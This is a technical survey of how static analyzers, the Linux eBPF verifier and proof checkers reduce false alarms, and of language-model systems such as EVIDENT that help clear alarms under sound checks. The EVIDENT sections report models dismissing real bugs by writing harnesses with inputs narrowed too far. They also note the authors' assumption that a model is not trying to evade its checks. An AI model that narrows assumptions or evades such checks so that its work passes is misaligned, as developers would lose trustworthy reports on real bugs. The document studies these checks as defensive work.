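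Tree Borrows achieved its 54% reduction in rejections by changing the rules, whereas NLL and Polonius Alpha model a program's behavior more precisely under the same rules. Tree Borrows follows one actual execution with actual values, so it has no such imprecision to remove. In terms of Miné's three sets, it enlarges S, the set of safe states, whereas a more precise analyzer shrinks A. Relaxing a specification is an easy way to reduce rejections, so the 54% means little without the proof that the compiler can still optimize the newly permitted programs correctly. Rust has yet to settle its official rules for unsafe code, as the Rust Blog noted in November 2026.

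## Automatic refinement and proofs supplied from outside, 2000–2026

Astrée's designers and the Rust team had to trace false alarms to their causes themselves. Since 2000, researchers have automated parts of this work. Some tools use a false alarm to work out which fact the analyzer lacked. In a newer approach, developed for the Linux kernel, an outside program proves the missing fact and the kernel only checks the proof.

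### Learning from a path that can't happen

In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. A tool that uses this method starts with a very coarse abstraction of a program and searches it for a path to an error. If there is no such path, the program is safe. Otherwise, the tool checks whether the real program can follow the path. Tools for C usually turn the path's assignments and tests into a formula, and a solver looks for values that satisfy it. If such values exist, the error is real. If not, the alarm is false, and the tool uses the contradiction in the formula to identify a fact the abstraction lacked, adds it, and searches again.

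For example, a device driver must never take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. This code obeys the rule:

```c
do {
    lock();
    old = count;
    if (request_waiting()) {
        unlock();
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != old);
unlock();
```

Suppose the first abstraction records only whether the driver holds the lock. The tool can't evaluate the loop test, so it allows both outcomes. It finds a path on which the driver takes the lock, finds no request waiting, repeats the loop and takes the lock again. To follow this path, the code would have to set `old` to `count`, leave `count` unchanged, and then find that the two differ. No values satisfy this, so the alarm is false. The tool missed the contradiction because the abstraction doesn't record whether `count == old`.

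The tool now also records at each point whether that statement is true. It is true after `old = count`. If a request is waiting, the driver releases the lock and the statement becomes false. Otherwise, the driver keeps the lock and the statement stays true. At the loop test, the driver therefore holds the lock exactly when `count == old`. It repeats the loop only when it doesn't hold the lock and leaves only when it does, so neither error can occur. Descriptions built from a few true-or-false statements like these form a *predicate abstraction*.

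Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research built SLAM around this cycle to check whether Windows drivers follow the kernel's rules for locks and similar resources. These rules suit the method because they depend mostly on the order of calls and a few simple comparisons. Drivers come from many companies and differ widely, but SLAM looks for new predicates in each one, so nobody has to design a domain for a whole program family. Microsoft later gave the technology to driver developers in its Static Driver Verifier.

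Refinement preserves soundness because every new abstraction still covers the whole program, but the cycle may never end. Suppose x and y start with the same unknown value, a loop lowers both by 1 until x is 0, and the program then requires y to be 0. Each false alarm describes a path with a fixed number of rounds through the loop. Refinement might add the fact that y is 1 when x is 1, then that y is 2 when x is 2, and continue forever, although x = y alone would be enough to prove the requirement. The digital filters in the Airbus software would probably be even harder. A solver can prove that the output stays small for any given number of rounds, but that proof need not contain an ellipse that bounds the output for every number of rounds.

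### Predicting where precision will pay

Counterexample-guided refinement adds precision after an alarm. Hakjoo Oh and colleagues (2014) tried to predict beforehand where more precision would help. Their interval analyzer for C could reduce false alarms by analyzing a function separately for each call, as Astrée does. Doing this for every chain of calls in a large program takes a lot of computation, and most of the extra work doesn't affect the alarms.

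They therefore ran a quick first pass that kept all calls separate but recorded only coarse facts about each value, such as whether it was certain to be non-negative. Suppose a function returns half its argument, and its callers use the result as an array index. One caller passes 8, and another passes an unchecked number from a file. The first pass finds that the index can't be negative for the first caller but can be for the second. Merging the two calls would lose this fact, so the main analysis keeps the first call separate. If every caller passed an unchecked number, separating the calls would gain nothing, so the main analysis would merge them.

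A wrong prediction can slow the analysis or leave a false alarm, but it can't make the analyzer miss an error, because both ways of analyzing the calls are sound.

### When an abstraction loses nothing that matters

Theorists have a precise test for whether an abstract instruction loses information. Let α(X) be the tightest description of a set of states X that the domain can express. An abstract instruction F♯ is *complete* if, for every X,

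α(F(X)) = F♯(α(X)).

The left side is the result of running the real instruction and then describing the states it produces. The right side is the result of describing the starting states first and then running the abstract instruction. Soundness only requires the right side to cover the left. If every step is complete and the domain can express the safe set exactly, the analyzer raises no false alarms (leaving widening aside), because its final description is the tightest one around the real states and so fits inside the safe set whenever the real states do.

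Adding 1 is complete for intervals, but squaring is not, even with the special rule for x\*x. If x can only be −2 or 2, its square is always 4, and the tightest interval is [4, 4]. But the analyzer describes x as [−2, 2] and computes [0, 4], so it would raise a false alarm about division by zero in 1/(x\*x). If x can be 0, 1 or 2, the tightest interval and the computed one are both [0, 4]. The rule is *locally complete* for that set because it loses no precision on the states the program actually produces.

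Full completeness is rare. In *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025) point out that the smallest refinement that achieves it may be the set of all sets of states, which leaves no abstraction. Local completeness is a more realistic goal because the designer has to repair the domain only where a particular analysis loses precision.

Their example models cars at a traffic light. The analysis must check that whenever the light is green, the car is driving in the next state. This is true, because the real green states, "green, stopped" and "green, driving", can lead only to "green, driving" or "yellow, driving". But the tightest available description of the two green states also covers "yellow, driving", from which the car may stop, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

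The method attempts a proof that tracks, at each step, a set of states the system can really reach and an abstraction of that set that covers all reachable states. An error in the first set is real, and if that set is empty at the end, there is no error. The proof fails at the step from green to the next state because the abstract step isn't locally complete there. The repair adds a description that covers exactly the two green states, which removes the false alarm. This automates the backward search for the point where an analyzer lost information, although Baldan and colleagues offer it as a theoretical framework, not an industrial tool.

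### The Linux kernel's verifier

The Linux kernel contains a sound-by-design analyzer, the *eBPF verifier*, whose users can't wait for researchers to refine it. *eBPF* lets people run their own small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor a system. A faulty program could compromise the whole machine, so the verifier analyzes each one when somebody tries to load it. It accepts a program only if it can show that the program uses memory safely and terminates. It has to decide quickly, and the program's author may be hostile.

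The Linux eBPF verifier follows each path through a program separately and stops after a million instructions. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how it tracks values. For each of the program's eleven 64-bit registers, the verifier keeps four intervals, a signed and an unsigned one for the full register and a signed and an unsigned one for its lower 32 bits. It also keeps a *tristate number*, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, 01x0 covers 4 and 6.

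The verifier uses each description to tighten the others. For example, the pattern 01x0 narrows the interval [2, 6] to [4, 6]. This exchange is incomplete because it passes on only outer bounds and leading bits. The interval [10, 14] and the pattern 1x0x have only 12 and 13 in common, but the verifier narrows the interval only to [10, 13].

None of these descriptions relates one register to another. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a safe program that the verifier rejects for this reason. It stores two stack traces, which are records of active function calls, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

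```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote. The second call starts where the first one stopped and may fill only the remaining space, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the starting position and the length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. Adding them gives [0, 1600], so the verifier rejects the program. Astrée raised a false alarm on the Airbus message program for the same reason, because it combined a late start with a high count.

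Another false rejection comes from a single imprecise rule, the verifier's rule for bitwise "and". The program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, which leaves 0 or −1, then ANDs the result with −134, which leaves 0 or −134. A later branch reads an uninitialized register, but it runs only if the value is −136, which is impossible. The rule loses the lower bound on the signed value, so the verifier treats −136 as possible and rejects the program. The signed interval [−134, 0] would have excluded −136, so a tighter rule in the existing domain could prevent this false rejection.

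The verifier also steps through simple loops one iteration at a time, and can reach the instruction limit on programs that a better method would accept, according to LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026).

### Branches that can never run

The verifier falsely rejected some programs because it mishandled impossible branches. Suppose a register's tristate number shows that its value is exactly 15, but its interval is still [0, 15]. An older version checked only the interval at the test "at most 10", so it followed the impossible branch and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. It then used the tristate number to raise the lower bound to 15, which produced the meaningless interval [15, 10]. The verifier reset the register to "any value" and continued, so it could reject the program because of code that never runs.

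In their 2026 paper, Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which Cilium, a widely used networking system, could not load valid programs after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost connectivity. Developers had patched individual cases for years. The paper's method instead treats a contradiction as proof that the branch can never run, so the verifier skips that branch.

This requires a fast way to check whether an interval and a tristate number share a value. The pattern x100 matches 4 and 12, so its range overlaps the interval [5, 11], but neither value lies in that interval. The new operation, `tnum_step`, takes a number and returns the next larger one that fits the pattern. Since 5 doesn't fit and the next value that does is 12, which is above 11, the interval and the tristate number share no value. Vishwanathan and colleagues extended the check to all five descriptions.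 They proved that it never discards a possible branch and that it detects every contradiction between the descriptions of a register. The check added 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average.

### What authors do after a false rejection

A programmer can often rewrite a rejected program until the verifier accepts it, but finding the right change is difficult. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message gives the point where checking stopped, not the earlier point where the verifier lost the fact it needed. Rewritten code may also fail later, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions for the same source.

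Another response is to weaken the guarantee. eBPF programs can call *helper functions*, which are kernel functions whose internals the verifier doesn't analyze. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that developers were adding helpers to get around the verifier's limits, and that these helpers also bypass its safety checks. A verifier that rejects too many safe programs can therefore make the system less safe.

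In 2019 Elazar Gershuni and colleagues presented PREVAIL, a separate eBPF analyzer that uses zones to relate registers to one another. The choice of relational domain matters for the stack-trace program, where the missing fact is that position plus length equals 800. An octagon can store that fact, but a zone can't because it bounds only differences. Cai and colleagues consider relational domains impractical inside the kernel because they take more time and add complicated code to a component that everybody has to trust.

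### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *proof-carrying code* (1997) avoids this problem by separating the search for a proof from the check. Whoever runs the program publishes a safety policy and derives from each program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The program's author must supply a proof of that formula. Finding the proof may take a large tool or a lot of time, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows a permitted rule. The author needn't be trustworthy. If somebody alters the program, the formula normally changes too, and the old proof no longer fits. If the altered program still satisfies the formula, it is safe to run.

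Necula and Peter Lee applied proof-carrying code to kernel extensions in 1996, when BPF, the predecessor of eBPF, was only a packet filter. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed it for eBPF. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su found a cheaper arrangement in *Prove It to the Kernel*, a 2025 paper at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems. Their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only where the verifier would otherwise reject the program. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, the message that proposed the code to the kernel's developers, explains the procedure:

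1. The verifier traces the register that caused the failure back to the instructions that determine its value.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records each calculation as an exact expression, without simplifying or approximating it.
3. It builds a formula stating that execution follows this path and that the safety condition fails.
4. An ordinary program outside the kernel gives the formula to a solver, which tries to prove that no values satisfy it.
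5. The kernel checks the proof and continues the analysis with the new fact.

For the stack-trace program, let s be the number of bytes that the first call wrote. The formula is 0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800. The exact expressions preserve the link between position and length, so s cancels and leaves 800 > 800, which is false. The proof is 852 bytes long and has 33 steps, 20 of which deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. For the program with the impossible value −136, the proof is 17,244 bytes long and has 715 steps.

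As in counterexample-guided refinement, BCF uses a solver to refute a suspected error path, and the analysis uses the result. But the kernel doesn't trust the solver, which has over 500,000 lines of code, so a checker of about 5,000 lines checks its proofs. If the solver fails or returns a faulty proof, the kernel won't load the program, provided the checker is correct.

### How many programs BCF rescued, and at what cost

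Sun reports that BCF verified 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, though most were far smaller than the largest, which took the kernel up to about three seconds to check. Cai and colleagues measured checking times of 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the proofs checked in the kernel, and a median of 110 microseconds for the rest. These times don't include the solver's search for the proof.

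The same source program can count several times among the 512 programs. Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of the kernel's eBPF code, asked why the project's collection held about 1,500 program files. Sun (2025) replied that there were 1,588, many compiled from the same source code with different settings. He had kept those that the verifier analyzed differently, judging by the number of instructions and states it examined. The 79% is therefore a success rate over distinct analyses.

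Starovoitov also observed that many of the failures were similar, and asked what weaknesses the verifier had beyond the three patterns he had found in the paper. The answer matters because, if a few patterns cause most false rejections, developers could add a few tighter rules to the verifier and do without a proof checker. Sun had only a rough list of error messages, including one that the program is too large, because sorting all the failures by cause had proved difficult.

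### What the kernel must trust

BCF moves the difficult reasoning out of the kernel but adds its checker to the code that must be trusted. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker when they tried to prove it correct. One bug let certain proof steps state any equation without a check. Steps of this kind made up 7.2% of the proof steps in BCF's own evaluation, and one occurs in the stack-trace proof.

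Another bug involved a rule for comparing two products, y·a and x·a. Over ordinary integers, if a is positive, the comparison gives the same answer as comparing y with x. This can fail in 8-bit arithmetic. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product y·a wraps around from 128 to −128, so y·a is less than x·a even though y is greater than x. The rule should have required enough bits to hold the product. Because any formula follows from a false equation, Cai and colleagues could use the rule to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula. In tests, a kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs.

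Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same proof format. They proved in Lean, a proof assistant, that Keel accepts a proof only if no values satisfy the formula, that it uses memory safely, and that its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Language models helped write the Lean proofs, which Lean then checked. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall.

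Keel's results support BCF's main finding. Of the 1,588 program files, a kernel with BCF's checker loads 1,226, and a kernel with Keel loads the same 1,226. So the gain in accepted programs didn't depend on the missing checks.

Developers can also extend Keel without changing its soundness proof. Keel's algebraic rules are entries in a table, and each new entry needs only a proof that its own equation is true. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules this way, with a median of 35 lines of Lean per rule.

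Even with Keel, the kernel's safety depends on the verifier that builds the formula. If the formula misdescribes the program, a correct proof doesn't show that the program is safe, and researchers have found soundness bugs in the verifier. Keel's guarantee also relies on the C compiler, the tool that prints Keel's verified code as C, and the mathematical descriptions of C, machine arithmetic and the kernel functions that Keel calls.

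### Other ways to supply proofs, and adoption in 2026

BCF runs the solver while the program is loading. In Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance, obtains the necessary proofs and stores them in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver. *VEP* (2025) requires more work from programmers, who must annotate their C code. A tool outside the kernel verifies the code, and a compiler carries the annotations over to the bytecode, where a small checker examines them.

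*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes supplying loop invariants as well. For a loop that reads a network packet, the invariant might relate the loop counter to the current position and the end of the packet. The kernel would only have to check this invariant, so it would no longer step through the loop repeatedly. Fink and colleagues have a preliminary prototype for a subset of eBPF. They still have to define a safety policy that covers the kernel's many functions and resources and that developers can maintain as these change.

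BCF appears not to have entered the mainline kernel by autumn 2026. In his first response, in November 2025, Starovoitov wrote that it wasn't yet a review. The May 2026 program of bpfconf (2026), the annual workshop of the kernel's eBPF developers, lists sessions on dead branches and loops but none on BCF. Fink's proposal for an October 2026 conference still describes a verifier that finds and checks its proofs inside the kernel. Cai and colleagues had to apply BCF's patches to a kernel themselves for their tests.

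However, the mainline kernel has adopted `tnum_step`, a much smaller change that adds a single operation to make the existing domains more precise. Its designers verified the operation with Lean and a solver.

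## Language models that help clear alarms, 2023–2026

Language models can read unfamiliar code, find the definitions that matter for an alarm, and suggest why the alarm may be false. Since 2023, researchers have used them in two ways. In some systems, the model decides whether an alarm is false. In others, it proposes something, such as a loop invariant, and a sound procedure checks the proposal, much as the BCF kernel checks a proof from an untrusted solver before using it.

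A system that uses a language model to clear alarms can keep its soundness guarantee only if a sound procedure checks the model's proposals, so that a bad proposal fails the check and the alarm stays. Dismissing an alarm requires ruling out every execution that could trigger the error, whereas a single such execution is enough to confirm it. A model's explanation doesn't rule out those executions, however convincing it sounds. If a sound analyzer raises 100 alarms and a model deletes 90 without a check, the shortened report is only as reliable as those 90 verdicts.

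### When the model decides

*E&V* (2023) describes an early attempt to have a model do the static analysis itself, by working through pseudocode step by step. The model couldn't reliably detect invented results by checking its own work. The system tested its outputs for consistency and repeated the analysis when a test failed, though an output that passed could still be wrong.

Later systems start from the warnings of an ordinary analyzer. Du, Feng and colleagues compared several of these systems at the Chinese company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). The best removed 94–98% of the false alarms at little cost. That figure alone can't show that a filter is safe, because a filter that deleted every warning, including those about real bugs, would remove 100% of the false alarms.

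Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example of a real bug that looks like a false alarm. It comes from an Android audio driver, and in simplified form the code is:

```c
int items[16];
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;   // value has 64 bits
int n = value;                    // n has 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
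```

The user controls `value` and can make the loop write just past the end of the array, even though the test seems to limit n to 16. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the test because it is less than 16, but its lower 32 bits are 17, so the loop writes to position 16. A model-based filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

### EVIDENT: the model supplies the context

Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer for C based on abstract interpretation, can follow `value` through the test and the conversion and detect the error. But a driver depends on so much of the kernel that analyzing all of it precisely would take too long. Analyzing one function alone isn't enough, because that leaves out what the rest of the kernel has set up.

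For each warning, Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, has a language model write a *harness*, a small program that creates the objects the driver code expects and then calls that code. Eva analyzes the harness together with the real driver code and determines whether the reported error can occur.

This approach can miss bugs because the model writes part of the program that Eva analyzes. In the audio example, the model might limit `value` to between 0 and 16, the range that normal use produces. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the driver still has the bug. Like an input range in Astrée, the harness is an assumption that can hide an error if it is wrong. Fully checking the harness would require the same precise analysis of the whole driver that took too much computation in the first place.

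Li and colleagues therefore restrict what the model may write. It chooses which objects to create and how to connect them, but every numeric input has to cover the full range of its C type. EVIDENT then makes three checks:

- **Inputs keep their full range.** EVIDENT compares each input's range just after the harness sets it with its range when the driver code starts. This check catches a harness that returns early if an index is too large.
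- **Eva reaches the reported operation.** One harness built an object with the wrong layout, and the driver code read past its end. Eva stopped there, so it raised no alarm about the reported operation because it never analyzed it.
- **The harness doesn't skip part of the reported path.** The original warning lists the places that the suspicious value passes through. One harness left a function pointer empty, so the driver code took a fallback route that bypassed one of these places.

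If a check fails, the model gets the details and can repair the harness. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in it.

The model may also start the harness partway down the chain of function calls that leads to the reported operation. The harness then skips any checks that the earlier functions make on the input. Skipping them can leave a false alarm in place but can't hide a bug, because it only adds possible inputs.

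### Results on 200 driver warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 of two detectors' warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared EVIDENT with two systems in which the model decides whether to dismiss a warning: BugLens, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also ran Codex with an added instruction to avoid dismissing real bugs.

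| Model | System | False alarms cleared (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to be cautious | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
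| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

EVIDENT cleared 48.8–63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and dismissed no real bugs. With GPT-5.5, the other systems were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT but dismissed 27.5–45.0% of the real bugs. Accuracy is a poor measure here because dismissing a real bug lowers it only as much as leaving a false alarm in place. Dismissing all 200 warnings would give an accuracy of 80%, which is higher than that of any system in the table.

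One warning shows why it helps to have Eva decide whether code is safe. A driver function reads a count from the user, rejects counts above a limit, and then fills two arrays. The limit and the size of the arrays are separate constants, both equal to 18, so the code is safe. Under BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini noted that it had to compare the two constants but never did, and it kept the warning. Under EVIDENT, the same model wrote a harness, and Eva used the constants' values to prove the array accesses safe.

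Li and colleagues also removed EVIDENT's restrictions to see which mattered. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks followed, the system cleared 116 false alarms but dismissed nine real bugs. In eight of these cases, the model had made an input range too narrow. When the model had to use full ranges, still without the checks, the system dismissed one real bug, and with the checks and repairs added, it dismissed none.

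In another test, GPT-5.5 received the finished harnesses and Eva's results and made the final decision. It cleared 98 false alarms, four fewer than EVIDENT, but also dismissed four real bugs. Three of these errors came from mistakes about C's integer arithmetic, and in the fourth it rejected a correct alarm from Eva.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 58 false alarms. The most common cause was imprecision in Eva itself (22 cases), which more precise domains or rules might fix, as they did in Astrée. Another 21 involved incomplete descriptions of kernel functions that the driver calls. Each attempt at a harness cost about $0.50, and processing a warning took about ten minutes on average, mostly for Eva's analysis.

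### What EVIDENT proves and what the test only observed

For every warning that EVIDENT dismisses, Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in the harness. The proof relies on Eva's soundness and on simplified versions of kernel functions that replace the real ones, and it applies to only one build of the kernel. In one case, the reported operation was unreachable only because that build had a hardware feature switched off.

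Nobody has proved that a harness covers every execution of the real driver that could trigger the error, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their checks look for mistakes they had seen models make, so other mistakes could get through. For example, a harness might return early unless two inputs are equal. Each input would still have its full range, so the range check would pass, but the harness would leave out almost every pair of values. Li and colleagues also assume that the model isn't trying to evade the checks.

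The zero in the table is therefore only an observation from a small sample of 40 bugs. If EVIDENT dismissed 7% of real bugs, it would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty, assuming the bugs were independent. They may resemble one another, since 39 of the 40 came from the same detector and from just two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model, although they finalized the checks before testing the four models in the table.

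EVIDENT only examines warnings from the two detectors, which may not be sound. It can't catch a bug they miss, so even with perfect harnesses, a clean report wouldn't prove that the drivers contain no such errors.

BCF avoids the problem with the harness because the kernel's verifier derives the formula from the real program, and only the proof comes from outside. A language model can have a similarly limited role if it supplies only something, such as a loop invariant, that a checker can test against the whole original program.

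### Loop invariants from a language model

Automatic refinement might never find the invariant x = y for the earlier loop, which lowers two equal numbers x and y until x is 0. Once somebody suggests the invariant, checking it is easy because it only has to hold at the start, stay true after each iteration and guarantee that y is 0 at the end. A bad suggestion fails at least one of these conditions. If x and y start at 5, "y = 0" fails the first, while "x and y are integers" passes the first two but fails the third.

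King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained small models to suggest invariants for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks them. Their system adds only the model's invariants to the original program, so the model can't weaken the specification to make its task easier. If the verifier rejects an invariant, the model gets the error message and tries again.

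King and Koutavas wanted models small enough to run on a programmer's own computer, but such models rarely found suitable invariants without special training. To create training examples, they damaged the invariants of verified programs with 26 kinds of edit, such as dropping a condition or changing < to ≤, and kept the versions that Dafny rejected. In each example, the model had to repair a faulty invariant with the help of an error message.

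Training the small model Gemma-4-E4B raised the share of 472 test programs that Dafny could verify with the model's invariants from 8.1% to 50.8%. For another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the share rose from 9.3% to 53.6%. The remaining programs stay unproved, but as long as Dafny's verifier is sound, a model's mistakes can't produce a false proof.

According to *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), most research in this area uses this "guess-and-check" design, but a wrong invariant could still mislead a developer who reads it without running the verifier.

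The same design can start directly from an analyzer's alarms. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system called Preguss, which uses abstract interpretation to find possible run-time errors and has a model write specifications that target them. Such a specification may include a condition on a function's inputs, for example that a divisor isn't 0. That condition makes the division inside the function safe, but it is only an assumption until the verifier proves it at every call, and the alarm can't be cleared before then.

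### Analysis rules from a language model

A model can also propose a new rule for the analyzer. A sound rule, such as the special rule for x\*x, works wherever the operation occurs, whereas an invariant helps with only one loop. Testing the rule on examples isn't enough, because it has to satisfy the soundness condition for every possible input description.

Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, used a language model to write rules for analyzers that verify neural networks. Such an analyzer might prove that no small change to an image alters the network's classification, and it needs a sound rule for each mathematical function in the network. The language model writes a candidate rule, and a solver-based verifier either proves it sound for all input descriptions or finds a counterexample. The system scores unsound candidates by how far real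 values fall outside their bounds, then returns the best one to the model with its counterexamples. The score guides the search but plays no part in the proof.

One of the functions was HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3 onward, and (x + 3)/6 in between. The analyzer bounds its output with one straight line below the curve and another above it. For x in [−4, 4], one model proposed x/8 + 1/2 for both lines. At x = 3 this gives 0.875, but the function's value is 1, so the upper line is too low and the rule is unsound. The lines (x + 3)/7 and (x + 4)/7 would be sound, because the curve stays between them over the whole interval.

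Gu and colleagues know of no earlier HardSigmoid rule that was sound for every input in this domain. The model's rules were as precise as the handwritten rules that already existed. GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid rule without counterexamples, while the three other models needed them.

The solver couldn't handle three smoother functions, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. They wrongly assume that one of the functions, GELU, always rises, so their rule takes its output range from the values at the two ends of the input interval. The rule as they describe it is unsound, because for inputs in [−2, 1] it gives an output range of about [−0.05, 0.84], but GELU(−0.75) is about −0.17. A solver's counterexample could have revealed this kind of mistake, and the mistake shows that the guarantee covers only the rules that the verifier has proved.

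### Ranking and pruning alarms

Ranking alarms by how likely they are to be real also reduces the work of examining them. Some analyzers, with or without a language model, estimate this likelihood from probabilities attached to each of their rules. Ranking alone doesn't affect soundness, because every alarm stays on the list. But people lose the soundness guarantee if they stop partway down the list and treat the remaining alarms as false.

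*Conflict Extraction in Probabilistic Datalog Analyses* (Chen, Sung and colleagues, 2026) looks for analysis results that can't all be true. In one example, an analysis checks whether cryptographic code might leak a secret key through its power consumption. It reports that variable c3 is independent of the key and that c5 may leak it. These results conflict because the first requires that c2 doesn't leak and the second requires that it does. The paper's tool, PPProbe, proves such conflicts with a solver and doesn't use a language model.

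Chen and colleagues then use the conflicts to prune alarms. They add a few observations from developers, and a solver finds the largest set of alarms consistent with everything else. The pruning removed 69% of the alarms on average in the power-leak analyses, 61% in data-race analyses and 13% in comparisons of program versions. In one power-leak benchmark it removed every alarm, and they confirmed by hand that all were false.

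If the conflicts and observations are correct, there are at least as many false alarms as the solver removes, but the removed alarms may not be the false ones. Suppose alarm A conflicts with both B and C, while B and C are compatible. The largest consistent set is B and C, so the solver removes A, even though A may be the only real error. This kind of pruning therefore gives up soundness unless something else proves that each removed alarm is false.

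Developers could use the same conflicts without this risk. If they examine A first and find it is real, then B and C must be false and don't need to be examined. If A is false, B and C stay on the list.

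## Keeping a tuned analyzer sound

Most of the gains in precision so far came from adding code, such as a rule for squares, a domain for filters or a proof checker in the kernel. Any of these additions can contain a mistake. A mistake that makes the analyzer less precise causes a false alarm, which somebody investigates, but one that makes it unsound removes alarms, so the people tuning the analyzer may take it for an improvement.

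A clean report can be wrong for three reasons:

- The theory is flawed. The GELU rule described earlier leaves out real values even if the code follows it exactly.
- The implementation has a bug, so the code doesn't do what a correct theory prescribes.
- An assumption about the environment or the language is false, as when a switch gets 200 positions and nobody updates the declared range.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a proof on paper doesn't catch a typing error in the code, and the new switch can still be a problem even if the code has no errors.

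### Random programs for Frama-C

Testing an analyzer is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for an arbitrary program. Cuoq, Monate and colleagues (2012), in *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, avoided this problem by using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs for testing compilers. The programs in their experiment took no input and ended by printing a checksum of their global variables, so compiling and running one gave the right answer.

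They tested Frama-C, whose value analysis was the forerunner of Eva. First they made the analysis behave like an interpreter. If every variable starts with one known value, each abstract instruction should return one value, and the analysis should compute the same checksum as the compiled program.

This mode never merges branches or raises alarms, so they also ran the analysis normally. At the end of each run, the analyzer printed everything it had inferred about the variables as a C assertion, such as x >= 3 && x <= 7. They added the assertion to the program and ran the program. If the assertion failed, the analysis was unsound. This test couldn't detect lost precision, because an assertion that was too weak still passed.

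Cuoq and colleagues used random testing to find and fix 50 bugs in Frama-C, though they don't say how many made it unsound. Correcting the slicer alone took 22 bug reports. Afterward, a release of Frama-C went through several CPU-months of this testing without a new bug. Regehr reports in *Randomly Testing a Static Analyzer* that Frama-C also exposed five bugs in Csmith.

### Contradictory answers

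Another approach is to run several analyzers on the same program and look for disagreements. Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2019), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, took 1,393 C programs from a verification competition, removed their assertions, and inserted new ones stating that some expression never equals some constant. They ran six analyzers on the resulting 25,960 variants. If most analyzers reported that an assertion could fail and one reported it safe, that one was probably unsound.

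They found ten distinct, undocumented problems in four of the analyzers, six of which affected soundness. One was in SMACK. In a loop that counts i from 0 to 100,000, the inserted assertion stated that i is never 13, and SMACK reported this as proved. SMACK's developers had added a heuristic that replaces large constants with small ones to check the competition's programs faster. Here it replaced 100,000 with 10, so SMACK analyzed a loop that stopped before 13. The developers confirmed the problem but kept the heuristic because it was intentional.

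SMACK's developers tuned their analyzer to a set of programs, as Astrée's designers did, but unlike Astrée's tuning, SMACK's heuristic doesn't satisfy the soundness condition. It even caused a false alarm, because SMACK treated i as 10 after the loop.

Comparing analyzers can't reveal a mistake they all share. *Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues* (Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues, 2024) instead checks one analyzer's answers to related programs for contradictions. In one program, a is an integer no greater than 1, x is a/2, and an assertion states that x ≤ 0. The assertion fails for a = 1, but the analyzer MOPSA reported it as proved. When the testing tool restricted a to exactly 1, MOPSA reported the failure. Allowing fewer inputs can't create a new failure, so one of the answers had to be wrong.

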